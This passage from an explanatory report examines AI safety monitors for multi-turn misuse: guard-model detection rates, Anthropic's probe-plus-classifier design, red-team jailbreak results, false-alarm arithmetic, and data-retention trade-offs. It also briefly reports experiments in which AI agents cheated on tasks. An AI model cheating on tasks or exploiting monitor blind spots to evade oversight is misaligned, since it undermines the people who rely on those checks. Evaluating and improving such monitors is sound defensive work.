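of training text. Generating the model's replies takes another 10,000 tokens of input. The list of user messages has about 1,000 tokens in total. On Kim's 779 training conversations, the cost fell from 15.7 million tokens to 169,000.

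When the trained guards check new conversations, the lists reduce the text from about 3,100 tokens to 175. But accuracy improved for only one of the three guard models. These are the shares of attacks they found on SafeDialBench, a set of multi-turn attacks:

| Guard model | Full conversations | Hyphens | Numbers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
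| LlamaGuard | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |

Qwen3Guard lost 60 points when hyphens were changed to numbers, although the messages were the same. That drop is hard to explain by what the guard had learned about harmful conversations. Its full-conversation result is also suspicious, because it was exactly 54.9 percent in all three training runs, while the results for every other setup varied. The 39-point improvement may therefore partly reflect a faulty comparison.

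The table also omits false positives, harmless conversations that a detector wrongly flags, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100 percent. Kim measured false positives only for LlamaGuard, on a small set with 93 harmless conversations. LlamaGuard wrongly flagged one or two of these and found 98 percent of the attacks. But it found at most a quarter of the attacks on SafeDialBench, so the small set is a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere.

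Deleting the model's replies also removes evidence. Kim notes that without them, the guard can't detect whether the model has started to comply. In the case of Allan Brooks, OpenAI's tools flagged ChatGPT's messages, which this kind of guard doesn't receive.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic built to guard its models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked the user's input and the model's output separately, so it could miss a harmful reply whose meaning was clear only from the input. To address this, the new version checks each reply in the context of the conversation.

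To save money, the system works in two stages. The first is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. The model computes this activity anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing and can check all traffic. It passes about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a second classifier, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

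Anthropic puts the extra computing cost at about 1 percent.

In a month-long trial starting December 1, 2025, Anthropic ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic, and it flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Red teamers also made about 198,000 attempts to break the system. They found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, but none that worked on all eight.

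Testers found 13 such weaknesses in the earlier version in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would expect to find about four in 198,000 attempts, but would find one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The improvement is therefore plausible but not certain. The tests included all kinds of jailbreaks, so they don't show how well the system stops gradual persuasion in particular.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

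Even a very accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people when the misuse it looks for is rare. Suppose a company has a million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000, or 100, involve a certain kind of misuse. Its classifier finds 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless conversations. It then flags

95 guilty + 9,999 innocent = 10,094 conversations,

and 99.1 percent of the flagged conversations are innocent. The false positive rate matters most, as the same example shows with other values:

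| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Innocent share of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 35,996 | 99.7% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 99.1% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 84% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 51% |

The first rate is *SpecGuard*'s better result. The third is close to the rate at which Anthropic's system flagged queries in its trial, but a conversation contains many queries. If each query had an independent 0.05 percent chance of being falsely flagged, about 1 percent of 20-turn conversations would have at least one false flag.

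Precision measured in a laboratory can therefore be misleading. About 95 percent of Magnet's flags were correct on a balanced test set, where attacks are common. In the example above, where attacks are rare, only about one in 500 of the same detector's flags would be correct.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If another classifier with the same error rates independently reviewed the 10,094 flagged conversations, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless ones would still be flagged. In practice, different classifiers often flag the same conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, which is one reason they combine a probe with a classifier.

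### What happens after a flag

Because false alarms are so common, the response to a flag has to be tolerable for an innocent user. A single refusal does little harm if the user can explain and continue. THRD's permanent refusal prevents users from getting a harmful answer by persisting, but it also prevents innocent users from explaining and continuing. On Llama, removing that rule raised X-Teaming's success rate only from 1.6 to 5.2 percent, so a milder rule might keep most of the protection.

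A company can also send the request to a different model. According to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, a report by the analyst firm Forrester, Claude Fable 5 could pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 percent of sessions. The user still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less damage.

Another option is to have the model handle the current request in a fresh context, without the earlier turns. Vaid's experiments on cheating agents give some reason to expect this to help, since a new agent that received only notes cheated far less than one that kept the whole conversation. But a fresh context also removes earlier refusals and warning signs, so a safer design might clear the model's context while the monitor keeps the full history.

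People review serious cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained reviewers read flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for investigation, and users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, and it may notify parents if a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress.

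Human reviewers can correct a classifier's mistakes, but at five minutes each, the 10,094 flags in the example would take them about 840 hours. A company therefore has to set a stricter threshold for sending a conversation to human review than for giving a cautious reply. OpenAI doesn't report how many flags its reviewers dismiss.

### The privacy cost of memory

To link conversations, a company must keep some information about them. For example, OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns, currently self-harm and harm to others.

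OpenAI reports that in difficult tests spanning several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. It gives no starting rates for these results or for those from single conversations. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations, unlike a mistake by a monitor that reads only one conversation.

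Anthropic's June 2026 policy for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is to store prompts and replies for at least 30 days, then delete them unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping them longer. The company's reason, quoted in Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory*, is that some risks appear only in patterns across many requests.

According to Forrester, the policy overrode earlier agreements under which Anthropic kept no data from certain business customers. Forrester adds that Anthropic doesn't train on the stored data and logs every time a person views it. These rules limit misuse, but customers still have to trust Anthropic with text it previously didn't keep. A later version of the policy, which Anthropic extended to Fable 5.2, has a separate section on zero data retention, so the June terms may no longer apply to every business customer.

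A monitor could store less. Magnet, for instance, needs only a list of the capabilities a user has obtained, so a company could delete the conversation and keep the list. But if the user appealed a flag, a reviewer would have no conversation to read and couldn't tell whether the flag was a mistake.
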